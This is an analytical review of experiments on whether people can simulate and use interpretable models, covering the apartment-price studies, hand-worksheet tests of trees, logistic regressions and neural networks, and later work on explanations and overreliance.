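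### Was the clear eight-feature model really the hardest?

The clear eight-feature group had the highest error of the four groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared it with the other three combined and found t(994) = 7.96. They had not planned this comparison, but ran it after their last experiment had suggested that too much information on the screen might be causing problems.

The comparison with the other three groups includes the clear two-feature group, whose low error makes the contrast larger. The black-box groups are the right comparison for testing whether visible weights did harm. The published means and test statistics imply a standard error of roughly $10,000 for the difference between any two groups. The clear eight-feature group was therefore about five standard errors worse than the two-feature black-box group, but only about two worse than the eight-feature black-box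 group. On the first experiment alone, it is safe to say that showing eight weights didn't help people simulate the model, but the evidence that it made them worse is weaker.

The researchers' explanation for why extra information could make people worse is information overload: a crowded display makes it hard to pay attention to what matters. They tested this idea in a later experiment on noticing unusual apartments, but that experiment had no simulation task, so the explanation remains a conjecture for simulation.

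Another possible explanation is that an unfinished sum can lead to a worse guess than no sum. Suppose a participant who sees eight weights looks at the 925-square-foot apartment, adds the contributions of the bathroom and the square footage, and gives up at $1,275,000. A participant who sees no weights might instead remember a one-bathroom, 850-square-foot apartment from the training phase, for which the model predicted $900,000, and guess something close to that, which is only about $100,000 off the model's prediction.

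### The replication with lower prices

Most Americans are unfamiliar with Manhattan prices, which might have affected the results. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the apartment prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them close to the US median. They also divided the weights by ten, except the weight on the maintenance fee, which stayed the same because the fee itself was ten times smaller. The prediction for the 925-square-foot apartment became $35,000 + $92,500 − $26,000, or $101,500.

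The results were almost the same:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features | $26,000 | $22,000 |

The clear two-feature group again had a lower error than the others (t(594) = −10.41), and the interaction was about as strong as before (F = 43.14). The clear eight-feature group again had the highest error (t(594) = 7.23 against the other three groups combined). It did worse than the eight-feature black-box group by roughly three standard errors, which can't be calculated exactly because the published means are rounded to the nearest $1,000. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in the second experiment either. But the four groups came out in the same order in two separate samples, so it is fairly likely that showing the eight weights increased the error somewhat.

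### Did people learn the two-feature model?

A small pilot for the third experiment gives some evidence that people remembered part of the two-feature model and didn't just enter numbers into its formula. For each apartment, participants estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. The researchers expected the first estimates to be similar in every group, since people made them before seeing the model's prediction for that apartment.

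Instead, the first estimates in the clear two-feature group were closer to the model's predictions than those in the other groups (t(239) = −3.42). The researchers suspected that people had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones. This interfered with an experiment about taking advice, so they changed the design to prevent it. It is a good sign for simulatability, because a model that people can remember and apply to new apartments comes close to meeting even Lipton's strictest version of the criterion.

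Participants' guesses for the last two test apartments, which the researchers left out of the averages above, suggest how people guess when they don't have the weights. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the rest of the apartment, and predicts $1,516,000. Participants in the black-box groups tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, as a person would. Common sense helps people guess a good model's predictions for typical apartments but misleads them on an apartment like this one.

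### How far the result extends

The experiment compared only two sizes of model, so it can't show whether accuracy falls steadily with each added feature or drops sharply somewhere between two and eight. It also can't show what happens with more than eight features, which most models in practical use would have.

The two models also differed in how intuitive their weights were. The weights on bathrooms and square footage make sense to anyone who has looked for an apartment. But the eight-feature model also subtracts $25,000 for each room in the total count, to account for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledged that people might have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake, and that this could have made them less willing to follow the model. It could also have affected simulation, since someone who assumes that more rooms must raise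 the price, and adds $75,000 for three rooms instead of subtracting it, ends up $150,000 too high. The weights on distance are just as strange, since they raise the price of an apartment that is farther from the subway. How easy each model was to simulate might therefore have depended on how intuitive its weights were, as well as how many it had.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need several models of the same size, some with more intuitive weights than others. It could also use invented features named with letters, as Slack and colleagues did, to remove people's expectations about the weights' signs.

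The participants were laypeople doing one kind of task. An appraiser who used the same eight-feature model every day would get faster at it and would probably find shortcuts, such as skipping the six extra terms, which changed the ten typical predictions by only about $32,000 on average. The researchers warned that results might differ for experts, other fields and other types of model.

Within these limits, the result supports Lipton's claim that sparse linear models are more simulatable than dense ones. It also suggests that models become hard to simulate with far fewer than the thousand parameters he thought were clearly too many, since people in this experiment did badly with nine (eight weights and the deduction).

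### Later experiments on the number of features

Two later experiments varied how many weighted terms people saw. Participants in both predicted a model's output from a list of terms that served as an explanation, not from a complete linear model they could step through. Both experiments therefore tested simulatability in the newer sense.

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, asked people to guess which of two bird species a classification model had chosen. The models drew on a set of 278 attributes, such as beak shape. Participants first studied eight pictures of birds, each with the model's choice and a list of the attributes that had contributed most to it. They then saw five new lists without pictures and named the species the model had predicted. Each list gave the already calculated contribution of every term, positive or negative, so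 participants did not have to multiply anything. Each version of the experiment had 150 participants.

With seven terms in the list, people were right 67 percent of the time for an ordinary linear model, 65 percent for a neural network, and 71 percent for the researchers' own model, which adds up weighted pairs of features as well as single ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. The lists for the network came from LIME, a method that approximates a black-box model around one input with a simple linear model. These scores may be slightly inflated, because Dubey and colleagues kept only the participants who got the first item right and scored them on the other four.

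The researchers then varied the length of the list for their own model and for LIME. In both cases, accuracy was highest at seven terms and fell when they added more. A longer list describes the model's sum more completely, so a person who used all of it should have done better. Apparently, the difficulty of attending to the extra terms outweighed the information they added.

The best list length for birds was seven terms, yet eight weights were too many for apartments. These results are compatible because choosing between two species only requires judging which one the list supports overall, while predicting a price requires calculating the total. The number of features people can handle therefore seems to depend on how precise their answer has to be, and no single limit is likely to hold for all linear models.

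Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, added time pressure. Participants used a fictional alien's physical traits and a list of weights to predict whether a rule would classify it as healthy or sick. Because the aliens were fictional, nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule was not linear, so the weights could change from one alien to the next. Some participants received a sparse list, in which some of the weights were zero, and others received a fuller list. Everyone studied ten examples with the correct answers and then predicted 30 new ones.

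The researchers expected the two lists to work equally well when people had plenty of time, and the sparse one to work better when people had to hurry, because it requires fewer multiplications and additions. As expected, they found no significant difference without time pressure. Under time pressure, there was still no significant difference among all participants, but the sparse list did better among the better-scoring half of each group (p < 0.01).

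This fits the idea that size matters because time is limited, but it is weak evidence. The groups had a median of ten people, so the better half of a group was about five. Selecting the highest scorers also removes much of the variation within each group, which makes any difference between groups look more reliable than it is. Nofshin and colleagues did observe that participants tended to score either close to perfect or close to guessing, depending on whether they had found a way to use the weights. If the apartment experiment had a similar split, its average errors would depend more on how many people did the calculation than on how accurately they did it.

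## Apartment prices: whether simulating a model helps people use it

People rarely need to simulate a model just to learn its prediction, because a computer will show it to them. The usual hope is that someone who can simulate a model will also make better decisions with it, following its good predictions and overruling its bad ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people do either by having participants estimate apartment sale prices after seeing the model's prediction.

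Before the first experiment, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature model on typical apartments. They registered no prediction about whether people would be better or worse at noticing the clear model's mistakes, though they suspected that seeing the weights would help. Understanding a model may make its mistakes easier to notice, but it may also make the model more convincing.

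### Following the model when it is right

The researchers measured how closely people followed the model by their deviation, |*m* − *u*ₐ|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u*ₐ is the participant's own estimate of the sale price. If the model predicts $1.0 million and a participant thinks the apartment sold for $900,000, the deviation is $100,000, however well the participant simulated the model. The averages for the ten typical apartments in the first experiment were:

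| | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black-box, two features | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black-box, eight features | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | $331,000 |

The clear two-feature group did not follow the model more closely than the black-box eight-feature group (p = 0.5; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). In the replication with lower prices, both groups deviated from the model by about $14,000 (p = 0.626).

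This result is unlikely to be due to too few participants. The $4,000 difference in the first experiment has a standard error of roughly $6,000. If the clear two-feature model did make people deviate less, the true reduction was probably no more than about $8,000, or less than 1 percent of the average apartment's price.

Participants who had a model were much more accurate than those without one, but they would have done better still if they had followed its predictions instead of adjusting them. The model's own average error on these apartments was about $180,000.

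The large differences in simulation had almost no effect on these estimates. The four groups' average simulation errors differed by as much as $129,000, but their errors on the sale price differed by at most $16,000. A likely reason is that participants could see the model's prediction by the time they estimated the price, so being able to calculate it themselves was of little use. To decide whether to accept the prediction, they needed to know how accurate the model tends to be, and all four groups had seen the same ten examples of its accuracy in the training phase.

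Participants may also have overruled the two-feature model because they could see six features that it ignored and thought it was missing something important. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after a model that predicts how often someone goes to the movies but doesn't account for the person having just broken a leg. The extra features added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, but nobody told the participants that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledged that people might have treated the two-feature model differently if they had known.

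Participants' stated confidence also poorly predicted how closely they followed the model. In the first experiment, participants shown the clear two-feature model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than those shown the black-box eight-feature model were in theirs, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the replication.

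### Weight of advice

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of influence because it doesn't account for people's initial estimates. Suppose the model predicts a price of $1.0 million and two people both give final estimates of $900,000. Their deviations are the same, even if one started at $600,000 and moved most of the way toward the model's prediction while the other started at $900,000 and ignored it.

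The third experiment, with 999 participants, therefore measured weight of advice:

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

where *u*₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the estimate after. The first person's weight of advice is 300,000/400,000, or 0.75, and the second person's is 0. A person who adopts the model's prediction outright scores 1. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned anything about a model, then went through the apartments again with its predictions. There was no simulation task.

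The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the black-box eight-feature model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.205). A fifth group saw the same predictions as the black-box eight-feature group, but with the label "Human Expert", and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

Showing people the weights may have made the model more persuasive in this experiment. Both clear groups averaged 0.64, while the black-box groups averaged 0.55 and 0.60, and the combined difference is larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.0013). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list this test in an appendix but don't discuss it. The result is weak support for simulatability, because the clear eight-feature model had as much influence as the clear two-feature one, even though people in the earlier experiments were much worse at simulating the eight-feature model.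 In the first experiment, the clear groups deviated slightly more from the model than the black-box groups did (p = 0.016), so the direction of the effect was not consistent across experiments.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers used the invented apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model's prediction is

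350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars.

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so it adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms that have to fit into the same small space. The eight-feature model makes nearly the same mistake, and participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million from either model. The apartment was invented and had no sale price, so the researchers could not measure the accuracy of participants' estimates. Instead, they treated a larger deviation from the model's prediction as a better correction.

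In the first experiment, estimates averaged $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two clear groups, and $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two black-box groups. People who could see the weights, including the $350,000 for each bathroom, corrected the model's prediction less (p = 0.003). The replication had the same result (p < 0.001), and this time the researchers had preregistered the direction of the effect.

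Participants also saw a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,190,000 for it, but it had sold for $649,000. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in their deviation from the model, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the sale price in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). These results may differ because deviation does not reflect direction, so a guess $100,000 above the inflated prediction counts the same as one $100,000 below it. The group without a model made the most accurate estimates for this apartment.

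In the third experiment, the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer statistically significant for either the two-bathroom apartment (p = 0.337) or the three-bathroom one (p = 0.847).

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why visible weights might have done harm in the first two experiments but not in the third.

One possible explanation was information overload: the model's weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already priced every apartment before they saw the model, and had probably looked at the layouts more carefully.

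The other was anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the sale price. For participants who had simulated the clear two-feature model correctly, that guess was about $1.5 million. Participants with a black-box model had tended to guess lower, which gave them a more sensible anchor. In the third experiment, participants instead saw their own earlier estimate of the price, which the model had not influenced.

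If the anchoring explanation is right, it counts against the idea that simulatability helps people catch mistakes, because simulating the model accurately would itself have made participants' estimates worse.

### What the fourth experiment can support

The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model and removed the simulation task. Half of the participants saw the weights and half did not. Half of each group also saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message pointed this out and asked people to take it into account.

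There were two unusual apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the 726-square-foot apartment from before. The other had only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,140,000. The average estimates were:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black-box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
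| Black-box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they had seen its weights, by about $110,000 on each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). Everyone corrected it more with the message, and the differences between clear and black-box models were no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

The fourth experiment's design can support the attention part of the account. Participants hadn't simulated the model, so they couldn't anchor on a simulated value, yet seeing the weights still did harm. The effect therefore doesn't require that kind of anchoring. Anchoring may not even have added much to it, since the average gap between the clear and black-box groups was about $125,000 in the first experiment, close to the $110,000 in the fourth. But the fourth experiment didn't compare people who had simulated the model with people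 who hadn't, so it can't show whether anchoring played a part earlier.

The evidence for overload is also limited. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the message eliminated the gap between clear and black-box models. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it reduced the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, but the published test statistics suggest that a reduction of this size could easily be due to chance.

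The message also can't rule out that the model's weights persuaded participants rather than overloaded them. A participant who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 might notice all three bathrooms and conclude that the high price is justified. The message would help this person too, because participants are asked to allow for the layout as well as notice it. Persuasion seems at least as plausible as overload, since a model with only two weights and a deduction is not much to read.

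### The case for simple, clear models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not conclude that designers should avoid simple, clear models. Some people, such as field workers who apply a decision rule themselves, need to simulate a model, and the clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model. The experiments didn't test this, but adoption could matter more than any of the differences between the groups, because people with a model made errors about $95,000 smaller on typical apartments than people without one. Policy makers may also insist on seeing that a model used in court doesn't include race or a proxy for it.

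The researchers could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would price badly. Reading the weights did help them find the model's weakness, but they were experts looking for one, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to look.

"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" suggests warning people when an input is unusual, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and showing the weights only on request. The fourth experiment supports the warning. The third is consistent with the idea that asking for an estimate first helps, but it changed several things at once. None of the experiments tested showing the weights only on request.

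### Later evidence on decisions

Later studies have had mixed results. Most gave people post-hoc explanations of models that nobody could work through step by step, so they provide only indirect evidence about simulatability.

The finding that explanations do little to improve people's accuracy has some support. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 participants estimate whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some also saw bar charts of the features that mattered most, either to the model overall or to that prediction. Neither chart made people's estimates significantly more accurate, and the effect on weight of advice was small and unreliable. Unlike participants in the apartment study, these people earned a bonus for accuracy,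 so a lack of incentive is less likely to explain the result.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, groups the apartment result on catching mistakes with several others in which explanations seem to have overwhelmed people and made them perform worse. But explanations can help if they make the mistake easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave people AI advice on solving mazes. When the AI's route went through a wall, people were less likely to accept it if the explanation highlighted that point than if the explanation stopped there. This comparison had only 31 participants, but it suggests that the apartment weights failed because a list of weights contains the cause of the mistake but doesn't mark it.

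More detailed advice helped somewhat in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of data. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 percent of cases when they saw only the overall recommendation, and in 66.9 percent when they also saw a separate recommendation based on each kind of data and explanations in words. But the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so people would have done better by always following it, as with the typical apartments. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one.

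Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested more directly whether a simulation test can substitute for a test of decisions. Their participants judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from these explanations, which is simulatability in the newer sense. They were right 64 percent of the time with either type of explanation.

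In another experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and then made the judgment themselves. Explanations raised their overall accuracy from 68 to 74 percent. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63 percent of the time if the explanation showed similar plates and 48 percent if it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). The simulation test had not shown this difference. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision.

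## Working through a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network by hand

Participants in the apartment experiments could see a model's weights, but they could also ignore them and guess. Every model was a weighted sum, so the results don't show how linear models compare with other types. Slack and colleagues tested Lipton's criterion more literally. They gave people worksheets that led them through every calculation in a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, and checked whether they reached the model's output. The experiment also tested the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are interpretable and neural networks are not.

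### The worksheets

The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants, and paid them $3.50 each. Each person worked with one model of each type, in random order. For each model, they did a forward simulation and then a counterfactual simulation, in which a single feature had changed slightly. All the answers were "yes" or "no". The analysis covers the 930 people who got a basic addition question right and said that they had answered to the best of their ability.

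Slack and colleagues trained the models on invented data. They drew 10,000 points with random whole-number features, mostly between −200 and 200, and labeled a point "yes" if one chosen feature was zero or more. They then rotated the points to mix the features, so that a model had to use all of them to recover the label. They left one two-feature dataset unrotated, expecting it to produce especially simple models. They describe datasets with two, four and eight features, although the logistic regression worksheet they print has five. Every model classified at least 99 percent of its test points correctly, so none was easy to simulate just because it had failed to learn the pattern.

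For the tree, participants followed a flow chart from the root to a leaf. For the logistic regression, they saw a row for each feature, with its weight and an empty box for the product of the weight and the feature's value. They added up the products and a constant, then converted the total to a number between 0 and 1 using a formula they could paste into Google. A result above 0.5 meant "yes". The formula was unnecessary, because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive.

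The network worksheet repeated this layout for each neuron, with one page per layer. At the hidden units, participants replaced a negative total with zero instead of using the formula. The next page showed their results as new inputs.

The size of the network is unclear. Slack and colleagues write that it had one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they print has two hidden layers of three. With two features, one hidden layer would take 22 steps by hand and two take 43, so the difference matters. The printed example has inputs *a* = −85 and *b* = −17:

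| Unit | Calculation | Total | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | −2.42*a* + 0*b* + 0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 |
| *g* | −0.21*a* + 0.05*b* − 0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 |
| *h* | 1.32*a* + 0.06*b* + 0.31 | −112.91 | 0 |
| *j* | 0*f* + 0*g* + 0*h* − 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| *k* | −1.02*f* − 0.89*g* + 0.81*h* + 4.09 | −221.19 | 0 |
| *l* | −0.39*f* − 0.23*g* + 0.31*h* − 0.73 | −85.06 | 0 |
| Output | 0*j* + 2*k* + 0.57*l* − 4.78 | −4.78 | "no" |

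No single step is hard, but a participant who loses a minus sign in the first row can end up with the wrong answer.

### How many people got the right answer

These are the numbers of correct answers among the 930 participants:

| | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
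| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone who guessed would be right half the time on each question, so the raw percentages overstate people's ability. One correction assumes that a share *k* of participants worked out the answer and everyone else guessed. The share of correct answers is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1. On the original input, this gives 54 percent for the tree, 27 percent for the logistic regression and 20 percent for the network. On the changed input, it gives 55, 25 and 7 percent.

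The correction assumes that people who didn't work out the answer were no more likely to be wrong than right, which probably isn't quite true. Of the 374 people who got the network's original output wrong, only 43 percent got the changed one right, which is lower than guessing would usually produce. Some of them probably made the same mistake twice, for example by misreading the rule for "yes". The 7 percent is therefore probably too low. On the other hand, some people may have estimated the sign of a total without finishing the sum, and the correction counts part of their success as calculation.

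Even so, participants did poorly considering that they were given every step. If the correction is roughly right, only about a quarter of them worked out the output of a logistic regression, which takes at most 17 steps.

Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, and they take better-than-chance accuracy as evidence that people can. The tree and the logistic regression met this standard. The network met it on the original input but not on the changed one (p = 0.78). The standard is low, since the logistic regression met it even though more than half of the participants got at least one of its two questions wrong.

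The tree was significantly easier than either of the other models on both tasks. The logistic regression was significantly easier than the network on the changed input (p = 0.003), but not on the original one. The comparison on the original input would have had a p-value just under 0.05 if the researchers had not multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. They also compared the models as if different people had worked on each, although everyone worked on all three.

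The researchers suggest that the two models had such close results on the original input because their worksheets were so similar. This seems right, because the network worksheet breaks the network into a series of small weighted sums and puts them in order. Someone who had only a list of weights would have to work out the order, and might do much worse. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment tested their worksheets as much as the models.

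For the changed input, participants saw their earlier calculations and had to give the new answer, with no new boxes to fill in. This takes very little work for a logistic regression, because only one product changes. In the neural network, changing one feature can alter every unit in the first hidden layer and everything after it.

It is therefore surprising that, for the logistic regression, people did no better on the changed input than on the original. One reason may be that an error in the earlier total carried over. Another may be that the researchers chose items so that the small change reversed the output half the time, so many of the inputs must have been close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", where a small slip is enough to produce the wrong answer.

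### Operation count as a predictor

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict, without a new experiment, how hard any model is to simulate. They proposed the operation count, which they obtained by running each model on each input while another program tallied the operations.

For a tree, the program counted three operations at every branch: looking up the feature, checking whether the path had reached a leaf, and making the comparison. It counted two more at the leaf. In one tree, the input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 passes through five branches and takes 17 operations, while *a* = −64, *b* = 115 passes through ten and takes 32. The researchers expected people to be slower and less accurate on the second input, even though the tree is the same.

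Before the experiment, the researchers registered the hypotheses that, as the number of operations rose, people who answered correctly would take longer and accuracy would fall. Response times did rise on both tasks. Accuracy fell clearly for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. The researchers judged these trends from graphs, and none of the 15 statistical tests they report covers them.

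The experiment also can't separate the effect of a model's type from the effect of its size, because the step counts for logistic regressions and networks didn't overlap. A logistic regression with two to eight features takes 5 to 17 steps by hand, while the smallest network takes 22. People may have found the networks harder because they were networks or simply because they took more steps. A logistic regression with 21 features would take 43 steps, the same as the printed network, so comparing those two would be much more informative.

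The count doesn't compare model types fairly either, because it gives very different tasks the same weight. Glancing at one branch of a flow chart counts as three operations, while multiplying −2.42 by −85 counts as little more than one. Slack and colleagues call their measure a crude approximation of what people do.

Prolific calculated that participants earned an average of $6.37 an hour, which implies that a typical participant spent about 33 minutes on the instructions and six answers. In the pilot studies, some people took much longer than the estimated 20 to 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten features. Working through the largest network by hand would take 58 steps with one hidden layer, or 79 with two. Since few people seem to have worked out the networks correctly, 100 operations is probably a generous limit for people without training. This limit is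 tentative because participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer and had no chance to practice.

*ReShap* (2026) uses the same kind of test for a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Its 50 participants were shown the tree and situations from the game, and had to infer the tree's action in each. The study used only one tree to keep the task manageable, so it can't help separate the effect of model type from that of model size.

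### Some steps are harder than others

The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* gives some idea of how much the kind of operation matters. Its 334 respondents, recruited through universities and social media, answered multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. One question asked for the value of (5*x*₁ + 1)/cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28 (the answer is about −41). Others asked how a formula behaves over a range of inputs.

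The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a formula to predict the result as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2*s* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*n* − 4.5*c*

*s* is the number of symbols in the formula, *o* is the number of operations, *n* is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as cosines and square roots), and *c* is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols and one operation. Taking a cosine lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the cosine is applied directly to a square root.

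The fit explains only about half of the variation, and the score includes questions that don't test simulation. Still, the result suggests that counting operations alone misses something important. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* treats short formulas as simulatable because people can inspect them directly, but by this score a short formula with nested cosines could be harder than a much longer sum.

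Logistic regression contains one such step, the final conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment could ignore it because they only had to answer "yes" or "no". The conversion matters when people need the number itself. In an example from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024), a feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit, which raises Alice's risk score from 0.10 to 0.36 and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.63. The same weight affects their scores differently because the conversion is not a straight line.

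In a survey, 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan saw the weights of a two-feature model, along with an input and its output, and had to say how a change in one feature would affect the output. They usually got the direction right, since it follows from the sign of the weight. When they had to choose the size of the change, the most common answer was "don't know".

The same people did much better when Dervovic and colleagues replaced the conversion in each model with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Alice's and Bob's scores would then both rise by 0.31. The share of correct answers about the size of the change was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher. Both versions of each model had the same number of features and weights, so their size can't explain the difference. However, the participants had to infer the formula from three training examples, whereas Lipton's criterion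 assumes that a person knows the procedure. People who knew the formula might have managed the conversion with a calculator.

### Does carrying out the steps amount to understanding?

Someone who fills in the network worksheet correctly has met Lipton's criterion but may have learned very little about the network, as the printed example shows. Despite its 43 steps, the network follows a simple rule. For whole-number inputs, it outputs "yes" when *a* is zero or more and "no" when *a* is negative, except at very extreme values of *b*. A negative *a* makes *f* large, which pushes *k* and *l* toward zero, so the −4.78 determines the output. Unit *j* has no effect on the output.

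A participant could fill in every box without noticing this rule, but one who noticed it could answer any further question about the network at a glance. For example, they could tell without doing any arithmetic that changing *a* from −85 to −90 leaves the output at "no".

In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic interpretability researcher Josh Batson contrasts ordinary programs with trained models. An engineer wrote every line of an ordinary program, so a person can step through the lines to find out why it did something. A trained model is more like something grown. A person can follow every step in the calculation of *k* and still not learn why it uses −1.02, because nobody chose that number for a reason.

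*one way to think about ml transparency*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes "theory simulatability" as a criterion to deal with this, in contrast to "decision simulatability", the ability to step through a model and arrive at its output. A model has theory simulatability if a person could study it for a few hours and then operate it with a pen and blank paper, without looking at it again, even if running it took ages. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, would pass because a person can learn how it works and then carry it out. A large neural network would fail because a person who had stared at its weights for hours would have "no clue as to why" it made its decisions once the weights were out of sight.

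Several commenters disagreed with the proposal:

- One objected that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any program, so the criterion excludes nothing. The post's author replied that the paper has to be blank. The person can't copy down millions of weights, so they must have understood the method.
- Another pointed out that a large decision tree fails too, since nobody would remember all of its questions. The author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones.
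- A person who knew the training data and the training algorithm could in theory train the network again on paper. The author answered that this would make the training procedure transparent, not the model.

The discussion ended up close to the idea of compressibility, or whether a model has a short description that a person can find. This seems to be the most useful part of the proposal. Few people would remember the printed network's 25 weights and constants, but its rule fits in one sentence. The network would pass the blank-paper test only for someone who had found that rule. Theory simulatability therefore depends on what people have discovered about a model, while Lipton's criterion depends only on the calculation.

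Following the weights does explain something in a logistic regression, where each product on the worksheet shows how far one feature pushed the total toward "yes" or "no". A person who fills in the boxes and knows what the features mean learns which ones mattered for that input. In a network, the product of −1.02 and *f* doesn't show the effect of a single feature, because *f* is itself a mixture of features.

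The counterfactual task tests part of what the forward task omits, because it requires working out how the output depends on the input. The logistic regression and the network were hard to tell apart on the original input but differed clearly on the changed one, so the counterfactual task added information.

It is still not a pure test of understanding, because participants could redo the whole calculation on their own paper and get the right answer without any insight. A wrong answer could also come from an earlier arithmetic mistake rather than a lack of understanding. A better test might ask people to describe the network's rule in a sentence, or to find an input that produces "yes".

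### Interpretable and black-box models in policy settings

If people can learn what a model does without following its steps, they might predict a black box's outputs as well as those of a model they can inspect. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two surveys, each with 168 participants who knew the subject. One asked people who worked in schools about models that predicted which students in Portugal would fail. The other asked people from the real estate industry about models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

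Everyone read an overview of the system that ranked the features by their importance to the model. Participants then saw one of the following:

- a decision tree, with its diagram
- a linear regression, with its formula and the cutoff for "yes"
- a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, with no further information
- the same forest with a chart from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output

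Each participant saw one of the interpretable models and one version of the forest, and predicted the output of each for a single student or house. The task was therefore forward simulation in the newer sense.

On average, people predicted the interpretable models no better than they predicted the forest (p = 0.296 in both surveys), and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people, and the researchers in the apartment study suggested something similar. Participants who reported being confused made worse predictions, except when they had seen the forest without a chart. This fits the overload explanation, but people may also have been confused because they found the task hard.

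Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, just as most people can operate a television. Their results support this only if "understand" is meant loosely. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can make a good guess about whether a model will flag a student, whatever kind of model it is. The surveys also took only about nine or ten minutes on average, so few people can have done much arithmetic. The experiment measured how well people anticipate a model's output from a summary and their own knowledge, not whether they can compute it.

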